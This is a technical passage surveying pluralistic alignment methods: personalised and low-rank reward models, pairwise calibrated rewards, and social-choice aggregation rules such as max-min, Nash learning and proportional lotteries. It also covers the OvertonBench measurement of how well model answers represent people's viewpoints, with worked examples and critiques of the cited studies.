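Chen and colleagues tested PAL on simulated people with a single interest, such as art or maths, with 10,000 users per interest. PAL's predictions approached 100% accuracy when K matched the true number of groups and each user had answered enough questions. In another semi-synthetic test, the researchers added colour filters to pairs of images to create two groups with opposite tastes. PAL scored 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single reward.

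The gain almost vanished with preferences from real people. On Reddit TL;DR, a dataset in which annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy for annotators in the training data was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the dataset was made. Its creators gave annotators a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed with the researchers often enough. Chen and colleagues argue that preferences collected this way reflect the opinions of whoever wrote the rubric. Similarly, in a large dataset of image preferences, different users who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time.

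That explanation is plausible, and it is a reason for caution in using ordinary RLHF data to look for diverse values. But the same result would appear if PAL could find groups only when they differ as much as art lovers and mathematicians do. Chen and colleagues also found in simulations that extra prototypes can reduce accuracy when each person supplies too few comparisons.

PAL's other weakness is that it stores weights only for people already in its data. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) avoided this by training a network to predict a person's weights from their five most recent posts. A developer can do this only if it has such posts and permission to use them.

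### Low-rank personal rewards

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 drop the geometry and build each person's reward from a shared set of basic reward functions. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, define person i's reward as

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}\, R_b(x,y)$$

This is the weighted sum of attribute rewards with personal weights, except that the developer doesn't choose the attributes. Training learns the basic rewards R_b and the weights together by fitting everyone's comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each person counts equally, however many comparisons they made. "Low-rank" means that the number of basic rewards, B, is much smaller than the number of people. To add a new user, the developer fits B weights to a few of their choices and changes nothing else.

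Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pooled model, VPL and PAL, all built on the same frozen representations from an existing reward model. These are the accuracies for new users who were not in the training data:

| Dataset | New users | Choices available per new user | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied setting | 1,000 synthetic | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
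| Reddit TL;DR | 20 real | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 real | 3.87 on average | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM test favours LoRe because each synthetic user's preferences are a weighted sum of the scores of ten existing reward models, the same form LoRe assumes. On the Reddit data, LoRe beats the pooled model by 2.4 points, about twice the typical variation between repeated runs.

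The PRISM result is the most impressive and the hardest to explain. LoRe predicted new users' choices as accurately as those of people it had trained on, even though it had only four choices between two answers from each new user. Four such choices have only 16 possible outcomes, so they can't reveal much about a person. PAL nearly matched LoRe for people in the training data (70.8% against 71.0%) but fell to 59.0% for new ones. Real preferences may vary along only a few dimensions, in which case four choices could be enough. Alternatively, LoRe's shared rewards may be better for everyone. Testing a version of LoRe that gives all new users the same weights would distinguish between these explanations, but the baselines don't include one.

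Other tests rank the methods differently. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), which introduced a similar method called PReF, reports that personalised answers beat the original model's answers 78% to 80% of the time with VPL and 56% to 61% with PAL. On PRISM, the much simpler approach of giving the model a participant's own written instructions had a win rate of 61.9%, against 76.7% for PReF after five choices and 80.2% after ten. That suggests people's choices reflect preferences they don't put into words. But Bose and colleagues note that nobody can ask the people in an old dataset to judge new answers, so evaluations of this kind rely on automatic judges, which tend to favour common preferences.

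Later work mostly refines the same idea. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) applies VPL's treatment of uncertainty to shared reward functions, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a reward model to adapt quickly to new users.

The shortage of raters is a more basic problem. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* derives a bound on the error of such models that depends on the number of raters as well as the number of comparisons, so extra judgements from the same few raters can't replace new raters. After *One Adapts to Any* filtered the Reddit data, only 40 raters remained, with about 3,750 comparisons each, and *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) used only the five most active. PRISM has many more raters but only about six usable conversations from each.

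### Matching a vote without knowing the voters

VPL, PAL and LoRe all need to know which comparisons came from the same person. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, need only the share of annotators who preferred each answer. They fit a set of k reward functions with weights α_1 to α_k that add up to one, and let each function cast its whole weight for the answer it scores higher. The set's predicted share for A is then

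$$\hat{p}(x,A,B) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,A) > r_j(x,B)\big]$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The set is pairwise calibrated if this share equals the true share of people who prefer A, for every pair. In practice the researchers allow an average squared error of ε.

Suppose three reward functions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On one pair of answers, 70% of people prefer A to B, and on another, people split evenly between C and D. The only way to make 0.7 from these weights is 0.5 + 0.2, so the first and third functions must prefer A. There are two ways to make 0.5:

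| Reward function | Weight | A or B | C or D, first solution | C or D, second solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A | C | D |
| 2 | 0.3 | B | D | C |
| 3 | 0.2 | A | D | C |
| Predicted split | | 70% for A | 50% for C | 50% for C |

Both solutions are perfectly calibrated. A single reward function has to assign 100% of the vote to one side of each pair, so its squared error would be at least 0.3² = 0.09 on the first pair and 0.5² = 0.25 on the second.

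A single Bradley-Terry reward can predict a 70/30 split, but a policy trained on it may still give A almost every time, as in the 60/40 example. This is why each reward function counts as a whole vote. Halpern and colleagues plan to train a separate policy on each reward function. If three policies serve users 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, they would preserve that split even if each always gives the answer its reward function scores highest. A developer could also show the policies' answers side by side, or pick the policy that best suits a particular user.

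Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is intractable in general (NP-hard), but the number of functions needed for an average error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The researchers build the set one function at a time, training the first on soft labels and each later one on the remaining error, then readjusting all the weights.

They trained sets of eight reward functions from Llama-3-8B on four datasets. MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and Reddit TL;DR contain human judgements, while PersonalLLM has ten model-generated scores in place of ten annotators. On all four datasets, two to four reward functions predicted the votes on new prompts better than the best possible single function, one that always sides with the majority. The improvement levelled off at about six functions.

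The baseline is the right one if policies follow the majority completely. But the comparison doesn't show that the set predicts votes better than one reward model trained on soft labels, whose predictions can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Small panels also limit how precisely the error can be measured. If 60% of people prefer A and four people chosen at random vote, the observed share differs from the true one by an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4/4 = 0.06. Even a set that predicted the true share perfectly would have that much measured error on average.

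To check whether the reward functions had learned different preferences, Halpern and colleagues had them rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. On a scale where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones, pairs of functions trained on MultiPref scored from −0.33 to 0.69. The functions differ, but a low score could come from a poor reward function as easily as from a distinct point of view. Each function after the first learns to correct its predecessors' errors, so it need not match any real person's views. The researchers also looked at which of the 100 answers each function ranked highest, rather than training the separate policies.

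Halpern and colleagues proved that removing reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population reduces calibration only slightly. This could keep extreme views out of a product, but it could also remove a minority's views. Suppose 95% of people agree on every question and 5% always take the opposite side. A reward function that represents the 5% disagrees with a randomly chosen person 95% of the time, compared with 5% for the majority's function, so it would count as an outlier. Removing it would reduce calibration only slightly because the group is small.

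### One set of votes, many possible populations

The two solutions in the C and D example describe different populations. Everyone who prefers B also prefers D in the first solution and C in the second. If B is the religious answer and D the short one, the same votes could come from a population where religious people all want short answers or one where they all want long answers. Halpern and colleagues note that without annotator identities, infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same vote shares, and more votes of the same kind don't help. Because of this **identification problem**, they aim for any calibrated set of rewards and don't claim to have found the real groups.

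In this example a developer could settle the matter by having the same people judge both pairs, which is another reason to record identifiers. But identifiers don't solve the whole problem. Suppose LoRe finds two basic rewards, R_1 and R_2, and two kinds of user. One kind has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other has 0.4 and 0.6. The developer could define two new basic rewards,

$$S_1 = 0.7R_1 + 0.3R_2, \qquad S_2 = 0.4R_1 + 0.6R_2$$

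and give each kind of user a weight of 1 on one of them and 0 on the other. Every prediction stays the same. The first description says that everybody has mixed tastes, and the second says that the population consists of two pure types. The data can't show which is right.

An inferred cluster may also have nothing to do with a social group. VPL's encoder clearly separated the two kinds of UltraFeedback user, but the researchers had created exactly two kinds. In real data, the clearest cluster might be people who like bullet points, or people who tend to click on the left-hand answer. Zhang and colleagues found that length caused more disagreement than anything else, which makes such clusters quite likely. A developer that wants to call a cluster "religious users" needs evidence from outside the model, such as annotators' descriptions of themselves or a new survey of religious people.

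Defining groups in advance avoids this problem but assumes too much uniformity within each group. Halpern and colleagues point out that annotators who match on every recorded characteristic can still disagree sharply, and very small groups may not supply enough data to train a reward. A reward fitted to "women" or "Germans" still pools its members' preferences by Borda count and can hide a minority within the group.

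### Predicting a person and representing a population

LoRe and its relatives aim to predict what one user will choose, while pairwise calibration aims to reproduce how a population divides. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. If 70% of people prefer A to B, three methods might do as follows:

| Method | Individual choices predicted correctly | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|
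| Predict A for everyone | 70% | 100% |
| A personal model that is right about each person 75% of the time | 75% | 60% |
| A calibrated set, with one reward function drawn at random for each person | 58% | 70% |

The personal model is the most accurate about individuals, but its predictions add up to 60% for A because it makes errors about both groups and the group that prefers A is larger. The calibrated set matches the population's preferences exactly but is the least accurate about individual users. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model predicts minority preferences, since predicting A for everyone is right 70% of the time but wrong about everyone who prefers B.

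Personal models also inherit the limits of their sample, so even perfect predictions for PRISM's participants would not describe the wider public.

In a private conversation about a holiday or a cover letter, the model only has to predict what that user prefers, so the make-up of the population is irrelevant. The make-up matters when many people share one answer, as with a public information service or a developer's rule about political neutrality. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) asks what it means to align a model to "the people" if their preferences differ, and a more accurate reward for each person doesn't answer that question. The same question arises for new users, because they have made no choices from which to infer their preferences. Chen and colleagues suggest starting them at an average of everyone PAL already has data on, so they get a pooled reward until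 they have supplied some comparisons.

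## Choosing one policy from conflicting rewards

A reward for each group shows what that group wants, but not what a model that serves every group should do. Suppose three groups share a public information service, and there are three possible answers to one prompt. Their rewards are:

| Group | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 25% of users | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
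| 15% of users | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The majority loves X and gets nothing from Z, while the other two groups want nearly the opposite. Y, which might be an answer that describes both positions, is nobody's first choice, but everyone finds it tolerable. To choose a policy from these nine numbers, the developer needs an aggregation rule, and every such rule depends on a judgement about fairness that can't be derived from preference data.

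### Five rules, one example

Let w_g be group g's share of users, and R_g(π) the average reward that the group gets from policy π. The simplest rule is the weighted mean:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_g w_g R_g(\pi)$$

X's average is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.65, compared with 0.585 for Y and 0.385 for Z, so the model always gives X. The rule assumes that a large enough gain for some people makes up for any loss to others. Its best-known defence is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) sets out. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles obey the axioms of expected utility, that society's do too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. It follows that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with equal weights if it treats people symmetrically.

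Max-min looks only at whoever is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_g R_g(\pi)$$

Max-min picks Y among the single answers because Y gives every group at least 0.5, while X and Z each leave some group with nothing. A policy can also mix answers, and giving Y 90% of the time and Z 10% is slightly better by this rule because the majority and the smallest group then both get 0.54. That preference violates Harsanyi's conditions, since someone who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a mixture of two options to both of them. A supporter of max-min has to reply that society should care about how rewards are spread as well as how large they are.

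Other rules ignore the size of rewards and count only who prefers what. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from policy π to one from policy π′. The Nash equilibrium rule picks the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Since 60% of users prefer X to Y and 60% prefer X to Z, the model always gives X. Maximal lotteries, an older rule from voting theory, start from the margin M(y, y′), which is the share of people who prefer y to y′ minus the share who prefer y′ to y. A policy π is a maximal lottery if no other policy beats it on average:

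$$\sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\, M(y,y')\, \pi'(y') \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } \pi'$$

This also selects X. The two rules agree whenever indifferent people choose at random and nothing ties the policy to a reference model. Both give each person one vote and let the majority win, however mild its preference.

A proportional lottery gives each group its favourite answer as often as the group's share of the population:

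$$\pi(y) = \sum_g w_g\, \mathbf{1}\big[y \text{ is group } g\text{'s favourite}\big]$$

This assumes that a group of 15% is entitled to have its way 15% of the time. Both smaller groups like Z best, so the model gives X 60% of the time and Z 40%.

| Rule | Answers given | 60% group | 25% group | 15% group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, Nash equilibrium, maximal lottery | X | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.65 |
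| Max-min over single answers | Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.585 |
| Max-min over mixtures | Y 90%, Z 10% | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.565 |
| Proportional lottery | X 60%, Z 40% | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.544 |

Of these, only the proportional lottery reproduces the population's split, yet every group would do at least as well if the model always gave Y. The majority gets 0.6 either way, and the other two groups do better with Y. The lottery misses this compromise because it is based only on first choices. A developer who wants distributional pluralism may therefore have to accept a policy that is, on average, no better for anyone than an available compromise.

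### Comparing rewards between groups

The weighted mean and max-min both assume that a reward of 0.5 means the same to every group, which comparisons can't establish. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between rewards, so the developer could subtract 1 from all of the smallest group's rewards without changing any prediction. That group's rewards would then be −1, −0.5 and −0.1, and max-min would always give Z to help it, leaving the majority with nothing.

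This change doesn't affect how the weighted mean ranks the answers, because every answer's average falls by the same amount, but a change of scale can. Doubling the smallest group's rewards raises Y's average to 0.66, just above X's. Comparisons contain some information about scale, since people who choose more consistently get larger reward gaps. But a group might choose consistently because its members are careful or similar, rather than because they care more.

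A developer can put the groups on a common scale by setting each one's least favourite answer to 0 and its favourite to 1. In the example, this rescaling doesn't change which single answer either rule chooses. But it assumes that every group has the same amount at stake, which is hard to believe if the prompt concerns, say, a disability that only one group has. Rules based on votes avoid the problem because they don't use information about how much anyone cares.

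### Max-min training

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied max-min to language models. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. For a group u, they define the alignment gap as the difference, by the group's own reward and after the KL penalty, between the best policy for that group and the policy that ordinary RLHF produces. They prove that

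$$\text{gap}_u \ge C\,\frac{\epsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u)}{\beta^2}$$

where ε_u measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, η_u is its share of the population, β is the KL coefficient and C collects constants that depend on the model. The guaranteed gap is largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. The theorem compares RLHF with a policy made for one group alone, and if two groups' ideal policies differ, no single policy can match both, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces. The theorem shows that pooling disadvantages minorities, but not that max-min is the right way to divide that disadvantage among groups.

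The method itself works as follows:

1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The software assigns each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices.
3. Each reward model trains again on its own annotators' choices. The software repeats the assignment and the training until the groups settle.
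4. At each step of policy training, the software finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit hidden groups. They need annotator identifiers but no demographic details.

In a small test with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This was an easy case because neither group cared about the trait the other wanted, so one review could satisfy both.

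The larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing annotators from two groups with different preferences. After four rounds, the clustering had put every user in the right group. On one of three datasets, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, but with only 42% when the first group was ten times larger. GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' answers with the original model's. Averaged over the three datasets, the win rates were:

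| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, groups of equal size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, first group twice as large | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, first group six times as large | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the most unbalanced baseline by about 12 points for the minority, without doing worse for the majority. However, Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning its reward models from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairer comparison is with the balanced baseline, which it beat by about 4 points. Each win rate on a single dataset comes from 50 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points. The evidence that pooling fails minorities in unbalanced data is fairly good, but the experiment provides little evidence of how much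 max-min adds once the data are balanced.

Max-min also ignores a group's size, which protects small minorities but can give them something close to a veto. Suppose a fourth group, 1% of users, dislikes everything, and gets 0 from X, 0.1 from Y and 0.2 from Z. The max-min policy now gives Z 71% of the time instead of 10%. That raises the new group's reward from 0.11 to 0.17 and cuts the majority's from 0.54 to 0.17.

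Some rules fall between the extremes. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to maximise the average reward while limiting the harm to any person or group, with max-min as a special case. If the developer in the original example required a reward of at least 0.25 for every group, the best policy would give X and Y equally often, and the groups would receive rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.25. The developer still has to choose the minimum, which has little meaning unless the groups' rewards are comparable.

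### Averaging models instead of rewards

To try different weights on the same rewards, a developer would normally train a new policy for each set of weights. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a cheaper method. The developer fine-tunes one copy of a model on each reward, always from the same starting point, then averages the copies' parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$$

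Here θ_i denotes the parameters of copy i, and the weights λ_i add up to one. Changing the λs adjusts the balance between rewards without further training. Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense, but copies fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model tend to stay close enough for averaging to work.

The method relies on a working hypothesis that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the average of the copies' scores. Suppose one copy always gives X and another always gives Z. If the hypothesis holds, averaging them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives the three groups at least 0.6, 0.52 and 0.36, the same scores they get from the proportional lottery. The averaged model would do better if it produced something like Y, but this isn't guaranteed.

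Rame and colleagues tested this averaging method on LLaMA-7B, with tasks such as summarising news, answering technical questions and acting as an assistant. They compared it with training directly on weighted sums of the rewards, and measured how far each set of models fell short of an ideal point, so lower scores are better. On news summaries, averaging scored 0.367 and direct training scored 0.340. On Reddit summaries, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. Averaging therefore came close to direct training with only two training runs. Averaging four copies of the assistant, each trained on a different reward, also gave a reasonable trade-off between the rewards.

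These were all attribute rewards, and they did not conflict much. One summarisation reward measured completeness and the other factual accuracy, while the assistant's rewards all came from models that judged whether an answer was adequate. This is decent evidence that averaging can replace repeated training when goals are compatible, but weaker evidence that it would work for groups who want opposite answers. The λs also have to be chosen, so rewarded soups still needs a separate aggregation rule, which it can then carry out.

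### Nash learning and majority rule

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the Nash equilibrium rule. The developer trains a preference model instead of a reward model, to predict how likely people are to prefer one answer to another. The policy then learns to produce answers that the preference model favours over those of competing policies. In the main algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the initial one, which keeps training near the starting point. The paper tested the approach on summaries of Reddit posts. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible source of instability in simple self-play and proposed a more stable version for language models.

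Unlike a reward model, a preference model can represent cycles. Suppose Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of them prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. No set of scores can put each colour above the one it beats. The maximal lottery assigns each colour a probability of one third.

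*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proved that Nash learning approximates maximal lotteries. It builds on a 2024 position paper by Conitzer and colleagues, which argued that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, to handle diverse feedback. In experiments, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons. Two-fifths of the simulated people ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three-fifths ranked them blue, red, green.

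The policy trained with ordinary RLHF answered red almost every time, even though most people ranked blue first. Removing green from the options changed the RLHF answer to blue. A policy trained by self-play answered blue in both cases. When preferences were cyclic, the self-play policy gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF policy settled on one arbitrarily.

These results confirm the theory for one prompt with three one-word answers. It is less clear whether blue is the better choice. Everyone ranks red first or second, while two-fifths of people put blue last, so red resembles the compromise Y. If the majority likes red nearly as much as blue, red also has the higher average reward.

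The name "maximal lottery" is misleading for pluralism, because whenever one answer beats every other in a head-to-head vote, the lottery always gives that answer. With two answers and a 60/40 split, the policy never gives the minority's answer, as in RLHF without a KL penalty. Nash learning is a better way to follow majorities, but it doesn't itself protect minorities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that some of the links between these methods and social choice still rest on preprints and aren't settled practice.

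### Axioms that standard reward learning breaks

Social choice theorists often judge a rule by whether it satisfies basic requirements, or axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applied two of them to reward learning. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers answer A to answer B, A gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if an available reward function ranks every pair of answers as the majority does, the rule must produce that ranking.

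They proved that fitting a reward by minimising any of a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss, fails both axioms. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, and that each person ranks answers by such a sum. Because the reward has only a few weights, improving its fit on one pair of answers changes its scores for others. Training minimises the total loss, so it can rank two answers in the opposite order to the one everyone prefers if this improves the fit on other pairs.

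The assumption matters a great deal because, with an unrestricted reward function, the pooled fit ranks answers by Borda count, which satisfies Pareto optimality but not majority consistency. Ge and colleagues point out that a reward model is linear in its final layer if the rest of the network is fixed. Training usually adjusts the rest of the network too, so real reward models probably lie between the two cases. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does satisfy majority consistency if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Much existing data is labelled this way, but the majority for each comparison is then just one evaluator's preference.

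Ge and colleagues showed that replacing individual votes with majority votes can restore majority consistency, but that any linear rule which uses only the winner of each majority vote must violate Pareto optimality. Their own rule satisfies both axioms. It adapts Copeland's method, which ranks options by how many others they beat, and allows only rankings that respect unanimous preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a linear program that also satisfies both axioms and ranks first any answer that beats all the others.

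None of these axioms would help the two smaller groups in the example. Choosing X violates none of the axioms, since a majority prefers X to both alternatives and there is no pair of answers that all three groups rank the same way.

### How much average benefit comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked a more modest question, which is whether a method at least serves people well on average. They define a method's distortion as

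$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{average utility of the best possible policy}}{\text{average utility of the policy the method learns}}$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that in the worst case people get a third of what they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses between answers by a Bradley-Terry model of their own:

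$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,(u_i(A) - u_i(B))\big)$$

The number κ, which is the same for everyone, sets how reliably people choose the answer they like better. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

even with unlimited data. An example shows why. Suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest, while the other 80% get 0.1 from every ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and each ordinary answer is worth 0.08. But at a κ of 5, the minority nearly always chooses the special answer and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. It looks the same as all the others, and a method choosing among many answers would have to find it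 by luck.

Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model. RLHF does worse:

| κ | How often people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning, best possible | RLHF without a KL limit, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

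The guarantees are better when people choose less reliably, because hesitating between two answers shows that the difference is small to them. Someone who always picks their favourite gives the same vote whether they care a little or a lot.

With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with κ. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which most comparisons involve an answer that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misorders the only two answers the policy can realistically choose between. The proof depends on annotators comparing a very different mix of answers from the one the model produces. How bad RLHF can be when the two mixes match is an open question, and worst cases don't show how it performs on ordinary data.

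These results define success as high average utility, which assumes that utilities are comparable and that the weighted mean is the right goal. A method can therefore have low distortion and still neglect a minority completely. In the three-group example, Nash learning chooses X, which has the highest possible average utility but gives the smallest group nothing.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list chosen in advance, even when the groups overlap. Its method lets the policy give different groups different mixtures of answers, and needs only one comparison from each person. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method works for a product that knows which groups a user belongs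 to, but it doesn't settle what to do when everyone must get the same answer.

### Annotators who vote strategically

The rules described so far assume that people report their preferences truthfully. Annotators who know how a developer will use their votes may get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences, as the majority could in the earlier example where pooled RLHF chose a compromise.

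Group rewards give annotators new opportunities to exaggerate their preferences, even though they report choices and not rewards. If 70% of a group prefers Z to X, the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model is ln(70/30) = 0.85. If the members agree to vote together and 95% choose Z, the gap becomes 2.94. In the three-group example, doubling the smallest group's apparent rewards is enough to change the option with the highest weighted mean from X to Y, and making them five times as large would change it to Z.

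Max-min instead gives groups a reason to understate their rewards. Suppose rewards must lie between 0 and 1, so that a group can't simply claim to be miserable whatever the model does. If the smallest group says that Y is worth 0.4 to it instead of 0.5, the policy gives Z 18% of the time instead of 10%, and the group's true reward rises from 0.54 to 0.57. Understating too much backfires, because the policy then stops giving Y and mixes X with Z. Max-min also ignores group size, so a few coordinated annotators can get the same protection as a real minority if they make the clustering software classify them as a distinct group. A minimum group size would make this harder, but would also exclude real minorities below it.

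Voters can manipulate maximal lotteries too. In the colour example, suppose Ana's rewards are 1 for red, 0.8 for blue and 0 for green. Her honest vote produces the three-way lottery, which gives her an average reward of 0.6. If she claims to prefer blue to red, blue beats both other colours, and she gets a reward of 0.8 for certain.

The proportional lottery avoids this weakness. A person's vote matters only if the lottery picks them, and then they get whatever they named, so they have no reason to name anything but their favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this rule random dictatorship and prove that it is strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by lying. They also show that a single model can produce the same average effects, so the developer needn't pick a person each time. Another strategyproof rule is to hold a separate vote on each prompt and count only which answer each person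 prefers, so nobody benefits from exaggerating. Both results assume that people's utilities are linear in known features and that each decision is between two answers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that fits a separate reward to each annotator and takes a median, so that one extreme set of votes can't move the result far. It can use ordinary comparisons, but it is only approximately strategyproof, so annotators may still have a small incentive to lie. Complete protection against lying has a serious drawback in the three-group example, because a rule based only on people's favourite answers can't take into account that they would all accept Y.

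## What users receive and how success is tested

The rewards in the three-group example suggest that everyone would tolerate answer Y, but they don't show whether readers from each group would recognise their own view in it. To find out, a developer has to compare the finished model's output with people's views, and each form of pluralism needs a different comparison.

### Several views in one answer

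An answer meant to be pluralistic in the Overton sense can leave out a view that people hold, or include one that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani use a separate measure for each fault. If O_H is the set of views that people support on a question and O_M is the set of views in the model's answer, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

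In the car-free streets example, residents hold three positions. An answer that gives two of them and two that no resident holds has a coverage of 2/3 and a validity of 1/2. Either measure is easy to satisfy alone, because a model can get full coverage by listing every possible view and full validity by stating one popular view.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people whether they felt represented. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 contested questions, 45 of them from PRISM. They recruited 1,208 Americans, balanced by age, gender, ethnicity and political party, and gave each person three questions. For each question, participants:

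1. wrote a short statement of their own view
2. rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well each represented that view
3. voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. A model's score is its average coverage over all the questions.

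The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 0.39. Pooling their answers, so that a viewpoint counts as covered if any of the eight covered it, would raise the score to only 0.69. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.17, which implies about six viewpoints per question.

A second version of the score weights viewpoints by their popularity. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints, including support for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%). An answer that covered just these two would score 2/6 = 0.33 on the first version and 0.66 on the second. The models averaged 0.48 on the weighted version. A model that always covered only the largest viewpoint would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than that.

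These scores are less precise than they look. About 60 people answered each question, so a viewpoint had around ten holders on average, and one held by 5% had three. The average of three ratings can easily cross the threshold by chance. The threshold is also strict for divided groups. If six people give an answer 5 and four give it 2, the average is 3.8 and the viewpoint counts as missing, even though most of its holders felt fully represented. The study is good evidence that these models' answers left many people feeling unrepresented, but the exact score of 0.39 depends on how the researchers grouped people and where they set the threshold. The score also doesn't measure validity, since an answer loses no points for including a view that nobody holds.

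Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with ratings of political slant from another study, and found that models with higher coverage tended to be rated as more slanted. They suggest a possible trade-off between neutrality and pluralism. But the correlation was only −0.41 across seven models, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time if coverage and slant were unrelated.

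Repeating the study for every new model would be expensive, so the researchers tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict people's ratings on 15 of the questions. The prompt included each person's written view and their ratings of other models' answers to the same question. The predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 when the researchers reused the person's average rating of the other answers as the prediction.

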